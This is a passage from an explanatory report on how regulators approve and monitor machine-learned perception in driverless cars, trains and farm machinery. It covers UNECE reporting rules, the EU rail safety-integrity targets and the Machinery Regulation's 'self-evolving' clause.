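The way a vehicle drives can change even when the weights are frozen. The ITU's expert also warned that updates to map data can harm the performance of assistance and automated driving systems. If a new map wrongly removes a zebra crossing, the shuttle may approach the crossing faster, even though its weights are still those that the authority approved.

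### Reports from vehicles in service

A frozen network can still meet situations that nobody tested, so Regulation 185 requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after approval. In the 2023 discussion, the European Commission's expert pointed to in-service monitoring as a way to deal with the difficulty of evaluating AI. According to Sidley, the parallel Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to have processes to monitor the system's operation, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to revise their hazard analysis. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* divides the reportable events into "critical and significant occurrences".

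Experts are still working out what belongs on the list. In July 2026 they revised the draft guidance on vehicles that fail to reach a mitigated risk condition (the stopped state). One example now concerns a vehicle that does not reach a safe state in the way its safety case describes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they removed provisions on where the vehicle stops and postponed deciding what to do if the stopping place contributed to a collision. Suppose a shuttle stops as designed, just beyond a blind bend, and a van nearly hits it. The manufacturer might not have to report this as a failure to reach a safe state.

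Fast reporting matters because one software update can reach a whole fleet at once. Five thousand robotaxis that each drive 200 kilometres a day cover a million kilometres daily. If a new version causes a serious failure every five million kilometres, about six will happen in a month. Monthly reports, which the RDW requires from Tesla for its assistance system, would be too slow for such failures. Sidley's summary of the global text mentions no deadline. A sensible deadline for reporting serious failures would be within days, with the full investigation to follow.

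Reports also leave out people the network never detected, unless someone else notices. The manufacturer can look for such cases afterwards by comparing the camera network's output with the lidar recordings. Once an event is known, the required data storage system helps investigators because its recordings must be retrievable in standard formats. If the software is frozen, they can also run the exact version involved, provided the vehicle saved enough sensor data. The cause may still be hard to find, and Japan's October 2026 paper on end-to-end systems lists reproducibility and root-cause analysis after accidents among its concerns.

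Under the global text, the authority may ask for demonstrations, audits or additional tests to support a safety claim, and can use an in-service report to decide which. If the manufacturer does not correct a non-conformity in time, the 1958 treaty requires the authority that granted the approval to withdraw it. In a classical non-conformity, the cars leaving the factory differ from the one tested, for example because they have the wrong brake pads. With a machine-learned component, every car may have the approved weights, so the authority has to show that the approved design itself fails a requirement, such as freedom from unreasonable risk, which is much harder to prove.

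Regulation 156 requires that a vehicle be able to restore its previous software, or reach a safe state, if an update fails or is interrupted. It does not guarantee that a manufacturer can reverse an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive badly. Authorities would do well to ask manufacturers, before each release, how they would reverse the update.

Some of the drafting has softened the link between reports and repairs. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed that the guidance on reportable occurrences explain more clearly how monitoring, reporting and analysis connect to system updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it also proposed removing the word "expected" to avoid implying an obligation.

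### Early warning from safety indicators

Crashes are too rare to expose a bad update quickly. Suppose an operator first installs a new version in 100 robotaxis, and they cover 140,000 kilometres in a week. At one crash per million kilometres, the operator would expect 0.14 crashes, and even if the update doubled the rate, there would be a 76% chance of seeing none. Near-misses are more useful because they happen more often. If there is normally one every 10,000 kilometres, the operator would expect 14, and a rise to 28 would be hard to attribute to chance.

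The European Commission's October 2026 paper uses 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP2 study to assess indicators such as distance headway (the gap to the vehicle ahead) and time to collision. GlobalAutoRegs reports areas under the curve of 0.883 for distance headway and 0.832 for time to collision.

Headway and time to collision both contain information about crashes. The scores mean that, for a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, ranking by headway will rate the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, and ranking by time to collision will do so 83.2% of the time.

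Headway thresholds would produce a huge number of false alarms. If the headway values for crashes and normal driving follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of crashes will also flag 20% of normal driving. Suppose one stretch of driving in 100,000 contains a crash. In 10 million stretches, the threshold would catch 80 of the 100 crashes and flag about two million harmless stretches, or 25,000 for each crash caught. An operator could not investigate these one by one, and could only compare how often they occur before and after an update.

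The score also depends on when the researchers measured the gap. Just before a rear-end collision the gap is short by definition, so a high score at that moment would have little value as a warning. Headway is also no use for predicting a collision with a pedestrian on an empty road. Data on human drivers do not establish that an update which shortens the gaps will cause more crashes, since automated vehicles may react faster than people and so be able to follow a little closer safely. Manufacturers should still record both measures for each software version, because those records are needed to find out whether the measures predict crashes.

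### The Dutch proposal for an AI management system

For a meeting of the UN group on AI in late October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a different way to control updates. Authorities would audit a manufacturer's AI management system in addition to its existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The audit would cover how the manufacturer handles data, develops and validates models, controls changes and monitors vehicles in operation. Regulators would then not need AI test procedures for particular products or have to issue a new approval for each model update, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal follows ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for managing AI in organisations, and the car industry's own safety standards.

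The best argument for auditing a manufacturer's update process, instead of approving each update, is that approval delays corrections. For example, if a fleet drives a million kilometres a day with a known fault that injures someone every 20 million kilometres, waiting eight weeks for approval of a good correction means another 56 million kilometres with the fault and about three more people hurt. Slow approval also encourages companies to combine many changes in one large release, which makes it harder to find the cause of a regression. An audit can also examine the training data and discarded test results, which a test of the finished vehicle does not cover.

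The proposal is also a smaller change than it sounds, because Regulation 156 already lets the manufacturer decide whether an update affects an approval and does not require its auditors to know anything about machine learning. An AI audit would at least examine how the manufacturer makes that decision for a neural network.

The objection to this approach is that it moves trust from the product to the company's processes. In the umbrella example, the manufacturer could follow every procedure, record an improvement from 99.910% to 99.939% and release the update. An auditor visiting six months later would find the file complete. A new approval might also miss the problem, but it would give somebody outside the company a chance to find it before the shuttles receive the new weights. Current Dutch practice includes both kinds of check. RDW's *Software updates* describes how the authority first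 certifies the management system and then validates the manufacturer's tests or runs its own.

The proposal would also end the approval of each relevant new version before deployment, a condition the industry accepted in 2022. If an audit reveals that a company's change control had failed for a year, the company can return to the last approved version under the present approach. Under the Dutch proposal, the only version an authority had examined might be the original, several years old and unsuited to the current maps.

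Several governments have opposed automatic mutual recognition of management-system certificates, according to UNECE. Germany reported problems with assessment and enforcement in a case where one authority had issued the certificate and another the vehicle approval, and it wants the same authority to issue both. Industry associations replied that companies would then need two or three approvals of the same management system. An AI certificate would make this dispute more serious, because other countries would be accepting future versions of a network based on an audit they had not carried out and might not recognise.

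Authorities could keep much of the speed and still check the product. An authority could test every new version of a pedestrian detector on its own secret set of labelled images before release. At 30 images a second, 100,000 images take less than an hour. The audit would then cover the company's data and decisions, while the test would give the authority its own evidence about the weights. Quick checks would prove less for an end-to-end system, because it would also need simulated drives, and each retraining can undermine the evidence that the simulator is realistic.

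According to UNECE records, the UN group on AI has until June 2027 to submit a formal document. By then authorities should already be receiving applications under Regulation 185, and they will have to agree with each manufacturer on which updates need approval.

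## Trains

Metro trains ran without drivers long before cars did, using conventional software on closed tracks. *safe.trAIn*, a German-language Siemens presentation by Klein and Zeller, notes that such software cannot replace the driver on open lines. It can follow the signalling system, which controls how fast and how far a train may go, but signalling mainly keeps trains apart. On an open line, the driver also has to look out for people, fallen trees and cars stuck on level crossings. Running without a driver there requires cameras and a neural network to take over this lookout. Rail engineers call operation with no staff on board grade of automation 4, or GoA4.

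### Who authorises a train

*Directive (EU) 2016/797* (2016), usually called the Interoperability Directive, governs how trains are authorised in the European Union. The EU Agency for Railways authorises vehicles that will run in several countries. If a vehicle will stay in one member state, the applicant can choose between the Agency and the national safety authority, according to a recital reproduced by the legal database Lexaris. The applicant must show that the train's subsystems meet the essential requirements, work together and are safely integrated, and that the train is compatible with the network.

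Two independent bodies check this evidence. A notified body compares the subsystems with the EU's technical specifications. An assessment body judges whether the applicant has found the hazards and controlled the risks, under the common safety method for risk assessment in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, explain that a camera system that keeps lookout would count as on-board signalling equipment, for which this risk assessment is compulsory.

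Car makers mostly have to meet requirements set by regulation, and the authority or its technical service tests the car. A rail applicant has more influence over its own assessment. It normally appoints the assessment body, which may be part of its own organisation if it is independent and competent. The applicant can argue that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or by estimating the risk explicitly. The assessment body may not dictate which method it uses. The authority then decides whether it has "reasonable assurance" that everyone involved has met their obligations, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/545* (2018).

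Authorities can authorise a train type or a single vehicle, but only for a stated area of use, whereas a type-approved car may drive on any road. This restriction helps with a learned detector because a manufacturer can film every kilometre of a regional line in all seasons, although the footage cannot include everyone who might walk onto the track.

Under rail law, the applicant decides whether a change, such as an update, is significant by considering, among other things, its novelty, whether it can be reversed, and all recent safety-related changes that were not judged significant. Five small retrainings in a row could therefore add up to a significant change. Under UN Regulation 156 for road vehicles, the manufacturer assesses each update, so a slow drift in the network's behaviour could go unnoticed.

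### A hundred times the stopping distance

A vehicle that brakes steadily from speed *v* at deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. For a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) braking at 7 m/s², and a train at 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) braking at 0.7 m/s², this gives

car: 13.9² / 14 ≈ 14 metres

train: 44.4² / 1.4 ≈ 1,400 metres

The train travels about three times as fast, which multiplies its braking distance by about ten. Its steel wheels on steel rails also brake a tenth as hard, which multiplies the distance by ten again. Each second of delay in the detector adds another 44 metres.

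With the town shuttle's camera, a child one metre tall appears 71 pixels high at 14 metres. At 1,400 metres the same child would be less than one pixel high. To get 71 pixels at that distance, the train needs a lens with a hundred times the focal length, and an image 4,000 pixels wide would then cover only 56 metres. On a curve with a radius of 2,000 metres, the track 1,400 metres ahead is more than 450 metres to one side of where the train is pointing. The camera has to turn towards the track with the help of a map, and a cutting or a row of trees may still block the view.

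The detector also has to identify which track the train will take, since a person standing on a platform is not an obstacle. It must almost never report an obstacle on an empty track. At 30 images a second, a train takes about a million images in ten hours, so one false alarm per million images would mean an emergency stop every day.

Even a perfect detector could not prevent every collision. At full speed the train covers its stopping distance in 32 seconds, so it cannot stop in time if someone steps onto the track when it is less than 32 seconds away.

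### The driver as the yardstick

Human drivers cannot see far enough to stop from 160 km/h either. Tagiew and Balaji collected measurements of how far away drivers detect objects. The last column below adds the highest speed from which a train could stop within that distance if it immediately braked at 0.7 m/s².

| Object | Typical detection distance | Highest speed for stopping in time |
|---|---|---|
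| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m | 85 km/h |
| Car, by day | 300 m | 74 km/h |
| Person, by day | 240 m | 66 km/h |
| Person or car, at night | Under 60 m | Under 33 km/h |
| Fallen tree | 60 m | 33 km/h |
| Fallen rock | 30 m | 23 km/h |

The tree and rock figures come from Japanese accident statistics, so they leave out cases where the driver stopped in time. The other figures come from German field experiments. A driver who sees a person at 240 metres and brakes immediately from 160 km/h still hits them at 146 km/h. The horn is more useful than the brakes because it gives the person about five seconds to get off the track.

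Accident data from one European region similarly suggest that drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16–40%) and 12% in all conditions.

These figures matter legally because Regulation 402/2013 allows comparison with a system proven in use, and Tagiew and Balaji argue that the human driver can be that reference system. This route is attractive because a manufacturer would need to show only that its cameras do at least as well as a driver. But *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) points out that the driver's performance is hard to quantify. A simple assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours gives a demanding target, whereas the collision data suggest a very low one.

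Only matching the 12% would be a poor result for a detector, because a long lens could let it detect people well beyond a driver's range. A better target would take account of distance and visibility. For example, it could require the detector to find at least as many people as drivers do among those a driver could see at 240 metres.

The best public dataset does not yet provide that number. In a project for the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, where Tagiew and Balaji work, 43 qualified train drivers used two simulators and sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube on or near the track. The researchers recorded 711 reactions at speeds of 40, 100 and 160 km/h, but neither the project report nor the cleaned data give the number of cubes the drivers missed. The cubes appeared about 800 metres ahead, too close for a train travelling at 160 km/h to stop in time, and always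 on straight track. The drivers were expecting cubes, so they were probably more alert than on an ordinary shift.

When a system is compared with a human driver, adding a second kind of sensor could make the train safer but harder to authorise. The comparison is fairly simple for an ordinary colour camera, which experts accept as similar to the human eye. For a different kind of sensor, such as lidar, the manufacturer needs another reference system or another kind of argument to show that the system is at least as safe.

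### What the rail standards require

Three European standards from CENELEC, the electrotechnical standards body, cover the engineering. With EN 50126, engineers analyse risks over a system's life and derive its safety requirements. Its second part, as summarised by NEK (2017), the Norwegian standards body, includes methods for assigning a safety integrity level (SIL) to each electronic function. Each level allows a range of dangerous failure rates:

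| Level | Tolerable failures per hour and function | Strictest limit, in continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | One in about 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | One in about 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | One in about 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | One in about 114,000 years |

EN 50129 deals with the safety case for electronic signalling systems and requires an independent safety assessment. A new edition, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), appeared in May 2026. Its list of significant changes includes cybersecurity, software tools and qualification tests, but not machine learning. The new edition applies only to functional safety, not to the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers for road vehicles.

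CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the software standard EN 50716, rates artificial intelligence and machine learning "NR", or not recommended, as a software architecture technique at all four integrity levels. For basic integrity, the category below SIL 1, it makes no recommendation either way. A developer may still use a technique rated NR but must document the reasons, which the assessor may accept. The standard also lists approved combinations of techniques that an assessor must accept if the developer applies them correctly, but none of them includes machine learning.

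An annex gives four reasons for caution. Nobody can yet be confident of showing that the training data are complete enough, that tests have covered the trained software, or that the network has learned the right function. The fourth reason is that small changes to an image can completely change the result. The annex concludes that "any form of generally-recognized good practice has yet to emerge".

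In April 2026 CENELEC circulated a draft amendment on AI, *Railway Applications* (2026), for comment until 26 June. It adds guidance, mostly on using AI tools to develop software, but no new technical requirements, and it offers almost nothing to a manufacturer of an obstacle detector. The project description published by EVS, the Estonian standards body, refers to the potential of AI in "non-safety-critical areas".

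*Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) attributes the lack of a standard certification route to neural networks' limited interpretability and "non-deterministic behavior". Limited interpretability is the stronger reason, because freezing the weights largely removes the non-determinism but does not help an assessor predict the network's output for a new image.

### Why failures per hour are hard to show

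Engineers can calculate the failure rate of hardware from the known failure rates of its parts. Software does not wear out, so the rail standards rely mainly on strict development methods to keep errors out, and a higher safety integrity level (SIL) requires stricter methods. Neither approach works well for a neural network.

Thomas and Conrad explain why the development methods are poorly suited to neural networks. Engineers normally trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, but no particular weights implement "detect a person lying between the rails". Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests have run, because ordinary code has many branches and an untested branch may hide an error. But a typical network performs much the same calculations on every image, so a single random photograph can run nearly all the code while revealing almost nothing about how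 well the network detects people.

The alternative is to count failures. Regulation 402/2013 sets a design target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour where a failure could directly kill a small number of people, and 10⁻⁹ where it could directly cause a disaster with many deaths. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁷ takes 30 million failure-free hours, as it does for road vehicles. A hundred trains running 15 hours a day would need 55 years to show that rate and about 5,500 years to show 10⁻⁹.

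Most of those hours would also be uninformative, because a detector can miss an obstacle only when there is one. It makes more sense to separate how often obstacles appear from how often the detector misses them. The German project safe.trAIn considered a 1% probability of failure on demand an appropriate target. If an obstacle that the train could stop for appears once in 10,000 hours, the rate of dangerous misses is

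1/10,000 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁶ per hour

which is at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. With an obstacle every 1,000 hours, the same detector would be ten times worse by this measure. The rate per hour therefore depends on the line as well as the network.

A 1% target can at least be tested. As with the shuttle, it takes 299 successes in a row, and a manufacturer can stage the obstacles on a test track instead of waiting three million hours for them to occur. The hard part is choosing 299 obstacles that represent what will be on the line.

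Several detectors together could meet a stricter target than one alone. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) analysed a design for slow freight trains with three independent modules, each with two channels, and a voter that combines their results. They concluded that a railway could place high confidence in such a system despite realistic errors in the neural networks. That conclusion depends on the modules' errors being independent. If they are, three modules that each miss one obstacle in 100 would all miss the same obstacle once in a million. But if one obstacle in 1,000 is a dark object on dark ballast that defeats all three, the rate at which they all fail is at least a thousand times higher.

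### What safe.trAIn could and could not show

safe.trAIn was the most thorough attempt to build an argument that a rail authority could accept. The project ended on 31 March 2025, according to Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025), in *Safe.trAIn*. Its example was a driverless regional train on an open line. The partners developed the system as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field, as DIN, the German standards body, describes.

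The safety argument started from a list of 22 known weaknesses of machine learning, such as inaccurate labels or a lack of robustness. For each weakness, the engineers wrote goals specific to the train, turned these into requirements with a measurable threshold where possible, and looked for evidence. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) illustrates the method with a component that marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. The other components need this result to detect whether a person is in the train's path.

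Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report the results. They found suitable methods for 17 of the 22 weaknesses. Some produce measurements, such as robustness tests, and others rely on reviews and documentation. The project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with four more:

- the gap between synthetic and real data
- unreliability in rare and difficult situations
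- uncertainty in the network's output, which the project did not address
- changes in the data during operation, for which methods exist but the project had not applied them

The last of the 22 is a change in what counts as an obstacle. The engineers considered it irrelevant because people will not evolve during a train's lifetime.

Seventeen out of 22 is a weaker result than it appears, because the missing four include the ones an authority would worry about most. The first of these four also weakens the project's own validation, since a virtual test field relies on simulated scenes resembling real ones. The thresholds depend on expert judgement, because nobody can calculate exactly how much a given weakness affects the safety of the train. Still, an applicant benefits from knowing in advance which parts of its case will be weakest. The project also produced two German specifications, according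 to VDE, an electrotechnical association.

Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, works on automation up to GoA4 in its R2DATO project. Its predecessor, Shift2Rail, included work by De Donato, Flammini and colleagues on how to make intelligent train control trustworthy, which drew on other transport sectors. AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes how SAFEXPLAIN, a separate EU project, placed deep-learning detectors for people and obstacles inside a larger safety architecture. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the project has supplied standards bodies with example processes. This work may improve future standards, but it doesn't give an applicant a complete argument for approval.

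### A driverless run from the depot

In the most advanced German trial, AutomatedTrain, Siemens Mobility and the railway company Deutsche Bahn tested driverless trips between depots and stations. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the railway's digitalisation programme, the partners chose two prototype trains, a Siemens Mireo and a Stuttgart S-Bahn train, and planned to present the results at the InnoTrans trade fair in 2026. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reports that the Mireo started on command, ran a self-test and drove from the depot to its starting station, detecting and reacting to obstacles on the way.

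This was a demonstration, not an authorisation, and the article doesn't report the number of runs or missed obstacles. According to the article, the control platform puts the train into a safe state if there is a malfunction. This protects against a computer failure, but not against a neural network failing to detect a person.

Depot trips are a sensible place to start. At 40 km/h a train stops in 88 metres, well within the distance at which a driver can see a person by day. There are no passengers on board, and a false alarm delays only an empty train. But evidence from these trips would be of little use in assessing a regional service at 160 km/h, because the detector would have to work at 16 times the distance. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that railways do not use AI for safety-critical tasks such as detecting obstacles on the rails. They do use neural networks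 to predict when track equipment will need maintenance, where a mistake is much less dangerous.

### Fences and trackside detectors

A railway can also avoid on-board perception by keeping obstacles off the track, as driverless metros do with physical barriers. The assessor then judges fences, doors and conventional electronics, for which the existing standards work well. However, fencing is expensive for long lines with few trains. With fences on both sides of the track, a 20-kilometre metro line with 40 trains needs one kilometre of fence per train, while a 100-kilometre regional line with five trains needs 40 kilometres per train. Fences also don't stop trees or rocks from falling onto the track, and they need gaps at level crossings.

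Detectors beside the track can cover the gaps. Some British level crossings already use radar and laser scanners to check that the road is clear before a train may proceed. Each scanner scans a few dozen metres of unchanging road, so it can work without a learned component. The signalling system can pass on the result while the train still has room to stop. But for a train at 160 km/h, the check must be complete at least 32 seconds before the train arrives, and the scanner can't protect someone who climbs over the barrier after that.

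Railways can combine these methods. Under Regulation 402/2013, an applicant may use a less demanding target for a technical system if barriers outside it keep the overall level of safety the same. If fences at stations and footpaths kept nine out of ten obstacles off the track, the on-board detector could in principle miss ten times as large a share of the rest. However, the applicant would have to test the detector on the remaining obstacles. A larger share of these would be fallen trees and rocks, which human drivers often notice only in the last hundred metres.

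## Agricultural and off-road machinery

A tractor working a field at 12 km/h stops about 3 metres after its brakes take hold, so its sensors need far less range than a train's. However, a crop can hide a person until the machine is a few steps away. European law divides driverless farm and off-road machines between two approval systems, and only one has special rules for learned safety components.

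### A tractor or a machine?

Regulation (EU) No 167/2013 governs type approval for farm and forestry tractors and works much like the law for cars. It defines a tractor as a wheeled or tracked vehicle with at least two axles and a top design speed of 6 km/h or more. The vehicle's main function must be its pulling power, and it must be designed to pull, push, carry or drive implements.

Most other mobile machines need CE marking. The manufacturer assesses its own product against essential health and safety requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. This is closer to American self-certification than to type approval, although for some categories a notified body must also assess the product.

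The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, excludes tractors that fall under Regulation 167/2013 but covers machinery mounted on them. According to a recital in its signed text, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), it also covers vehicles that need no type approval under the laws for tractors, motorcycles or cars.

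| Machine | Probable route in the EU | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tractor with a driverless mode | Type approval | It pulls implements and exceeds 6 km/h |
| Cabless weeding robot with a top speed of 5 km/h | CE marking | It is too slow to count as a tractor |
| Cabless robot that pulls ordinary implements at 12 km/h | Open to dispute | It fits the definition, but tractor law assumes a driver's seat and a view from it |
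| Mining truck that never leaves the site | CE marking | It needs no type approval for public roads |

The maker of a fast cabless robot could apply for the new-technology exemption in Regulation 167/2013, which resembles the one Tesla used for cars, or argue that its product counts as machinery. The maker would be wise to settle which route applies with the authorities before designing the safety system.

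The choice of regulation affects how much scrutiny a person detector gets. Under the Machinery Regulation, a camera system sold separately is a "safety component" only if it belongs to a product that the regulation covers. The same camera with the same network could therefore need assessment by a notified body on a field robot but not on a type-approved tractor. This difference is hard to justify, since a person in the crop is in the same danger from either machine.

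A machine that drives between fields on public roads will also have to meet the European Union's law on the *approval and market surveillance of non-road mobile machinery* (2024). The law's technical details are unfinished. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) describe a first draft with 27 annexes that still needed revision in April.

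### Rules for machines without a driver

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. The directive was based on the assumption that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movements, and it had no requirements for autonomous machines, according to legislative background reproduced by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022).

Under the new rules, an autonomous mobile machine must work inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or carry devices that detect any human, domestic animal or other obstacle nearby. The manufacturer's risk assessment determines whether it needs both. The regulation does not specify a detection distance or an acceptable rate of failure to detect people.

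Where relevant, the machine also needs a supervisory function, which lets a person remotely stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. These commands may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. The machine must not run if the supervisory function is off. But the supervisor does not have to watch constantly, so the control system has to perform the safety functions by itself.

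### Can a frozen network be "self-evolving"?

The European Union requires a notified body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". When a manufacturer builds such a system into its own machine, a notified body must also assess that system, but not the rest of the machine.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after deployment or also those that learn only beforehand, as the vast majority do. The requirement applies to nearly every learned person detector under the broader reading, but to almost none under the narrower one.

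Read literally, the phrase describes a product whose behaviour changes by itself, so it does not cover a network with fixed weights. A recital supports this reading by exempting software "incapable of learning or evolving". So does the drafting history. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed all software ensuring safety functions, including AI systems, and the Parliament and the member states replaced this with the narrower phrase.

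Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* favours a broader reading, in which the test is whether a system can adapt. A model with fixed parameters may then count as self-evolving if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek would gain business from this reading. The criterion is also too loose, because every useful network responds to inputs it has not seen before.

Three better arguments support a similar conclusion. The exemption is for software that is also "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and nobody programs a neural network to recognise people in that sense. Another recital justifies third-party assessment by characteristics such as data dependency and opacity, and a frozen network has both. The literal reading would also leave the category almost empty, because the regulation separately prohibits a machine from modifying its own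 settings or rules if the change could be dangerous, and most changes to a person detector could be dangerous.

The wording therefore favours the literal reading, but the purpose favours the broad one, so a manufacturer that relies on the literal reading to avoid assessment by a notified body is taking a real legal risk.

The dispute may not matter for many products. "Protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons" are on a second list. A manufacturer may assess products on that list itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards (European standards that create a legal presumption of compliance) and those standards cover all the relevant requirements. Participants in the expert group were concerned that existing standards cover AI only partially, so a company that sells a learned person detector separately will probably need a notified body whichever reading is correct.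 It is unclear whether a robot maker that builds the detector into its own machine would need one, because only the machine-learning entry expressly mentions embedded systems.

The Commission's guide to the regulation could settle how it is applied, though the guide will not be binding. On 5 November 2026 the expert group approved four chapters, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by a supplier of CE-marking software, reports that the editors had not fully agreed on AI safety functions and were still finalising the text on autonomous mobile machines. Manufacturers may have to interpret the regulation themselves before official guidance appears.

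Older certificates remain valid until they expire, but they do not cover the new requirements. According to the European Commission, the manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate for AI safety, cyber safety or both where those requirements apply.

### Machinery under the amended AI Act

Machinery used to be in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so its makers would have had to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to Section B, alongside cars, tractors and trains, on 27 July 2026. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment for its AI component under the Act and another for the complete machine. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German occupational-safety body KAN, notes that legislators introduced the change at short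 notice and argued over it for a long time.

The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, including monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028. For the other products in Section B, such as cars and tractors, the Commission only has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Until machinery standards on AI exist, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act.

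The new requirements will cover only high-risk systems, and a safety component counts as high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment. A built-in detector that needs no assessment by a notified body could therefore also be exempt from the future rules on training data. Whether those rules apply may thus also depend on what "self-evolving" means.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 25119 covers safety-related control systems in tractors and farm machinery. It rates hazards much as ISO 26262 does for cars, partly by how well someone could avoid the harm. If nobody is in the cab, only the person in the tractor's path can do so, and they may be facing the other way. Engineers should therefore rate the harm as hard to avoid. Like ISO 26262, ISO 25119 offers no method for showing that a neural network running without faults will detect people.

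ISO 18497 covers automated farm machines. The 2024 edition has separate parts on design principles, obstacle protection systems, autonomous operating zones, and verification and validation. Precision Farming Dealer (2022) reports that California officials who examined the standard in 2022, presumably the 2018 edition, found definitions and general principles but no "specific benchmarks".

Test objects are a particular problem for learned detectors. Steen and colleagues (2016), in *Using Deep Learning to Challenge Safety Standard for Highly Autonomous Machines in Agriculture*, trained a network to detect the barrel-shaped obstacle specified in a draft of the 2018 edition. In row crops, 99.9% of its detections were correct, and in grass mowing 90.8%, but it did not detect people in the images. A barrel is a reasonable substitute for a person when testing a bumper or laser scanner, because these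 sensors respond to any solid object. To test a network that uses camera images, testers need real people or lifelike dummies in different clothes and postures.

ISO 17757, which covers earth-moving and mining machines, relies more on controlling the site. A mine sets aside an area for autonomous machines and restricts who may enter it. Manned vehicles there commonly transmit their positions by radio, so a driverless truck does not have to recognise them in an image. This works well where everyone passes through a gate, but a meadow beside a footpath has no controlled entrance, and walkers carry no transmitters.

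### A person sitting in tall grass

Suppose a driverless tractor mows a meadow at 12 km/h, or 3.3 metres a second. The grass is a metre tall, and someone is sitting in it with the top of their head 85 centimetres above the ground. The tractor brakes at 2 m/s² on the soft soil. Its detector and brakes take one second to respond, and the manufacturer wants a margin of 2 metres. The required detection distance in metres is

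*d* = 2 + *v* + *v*²/4

where *v* is the speed in metres per second. At 12 km/h this gives 2 + 3.3 + 2.8 = 8.1 metres. The same formula gives the highest safe speed for a given detection distance:

| Distance at which the tractor detects the person | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 3 m | 3 km/h |
| 5 m | 7 km/h |
| 8 m | 12 km/h |
| 15 m | 20 km/h |
| 30 m | 32 km/h |

Detecting a person eight metres away is easy if they are in plain view. *DeepAnomaly* (Christiansen et al., 2016) tested a method for finding anything unlike the rest of the field. It detected people at 45 to 90 metres, further than a standard detection network could.

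A camera 3 metres above the ground at the front of the tractor views a person in the grass at a shallow angle. The top of the person's head is 15 centimetres below the top of the grass and 2.15 metres below the camera, so the last 0.15/2.15, or 7%, of the line of sight runs through grass. That is 56 centimetres of stalks at a distance of 8 metres, and still 21 centimetres at 3 metres. To stop within 3 metres, the tractor would have to be moving at only 3 km/h, a speed at which a ten-hour mowing job would take 40 hours.

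More training images would help the network recognise a visible patch of hair or jacket, but not a person whom the grass covers completely. Before mowing, the farmer could search the meadow with a drone and a thermal camera, as some already do to find fawns. The search would miss anyone who walked in afterwards, so the field also needs a protected boundary. A square field of 20 hectares has a perimeter of 1.8 kilometres, which is expensive to fence but possible to watch with sensors along a mown strip. Someone who crosses the strip 100 metres from the tractor would take over a minute to walk to it, and the tractor can stop in a few seconds.

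A remote supervisor adds little protection at the moment of danger. If they take ten seconds to respond to an alert, the tractor travels 33 metres before they act. They also see the same grass in the same camera image. Supervision matters more after the tractor has stopped, when someone has to decide whether to restart it. A supervisor who sees only grass may dismiss a correct detection as a false alarm and drive the mower into the person. After such a stop, someone should walk over and look, or a different kind of sensor should confirm that the way is clear.

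Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer chooses between an enclosed zone and detection based on the risk assessment. The manufacturer should require both for mowing tall grass, but detection alone may be enough on bare soil.

### Few accident records

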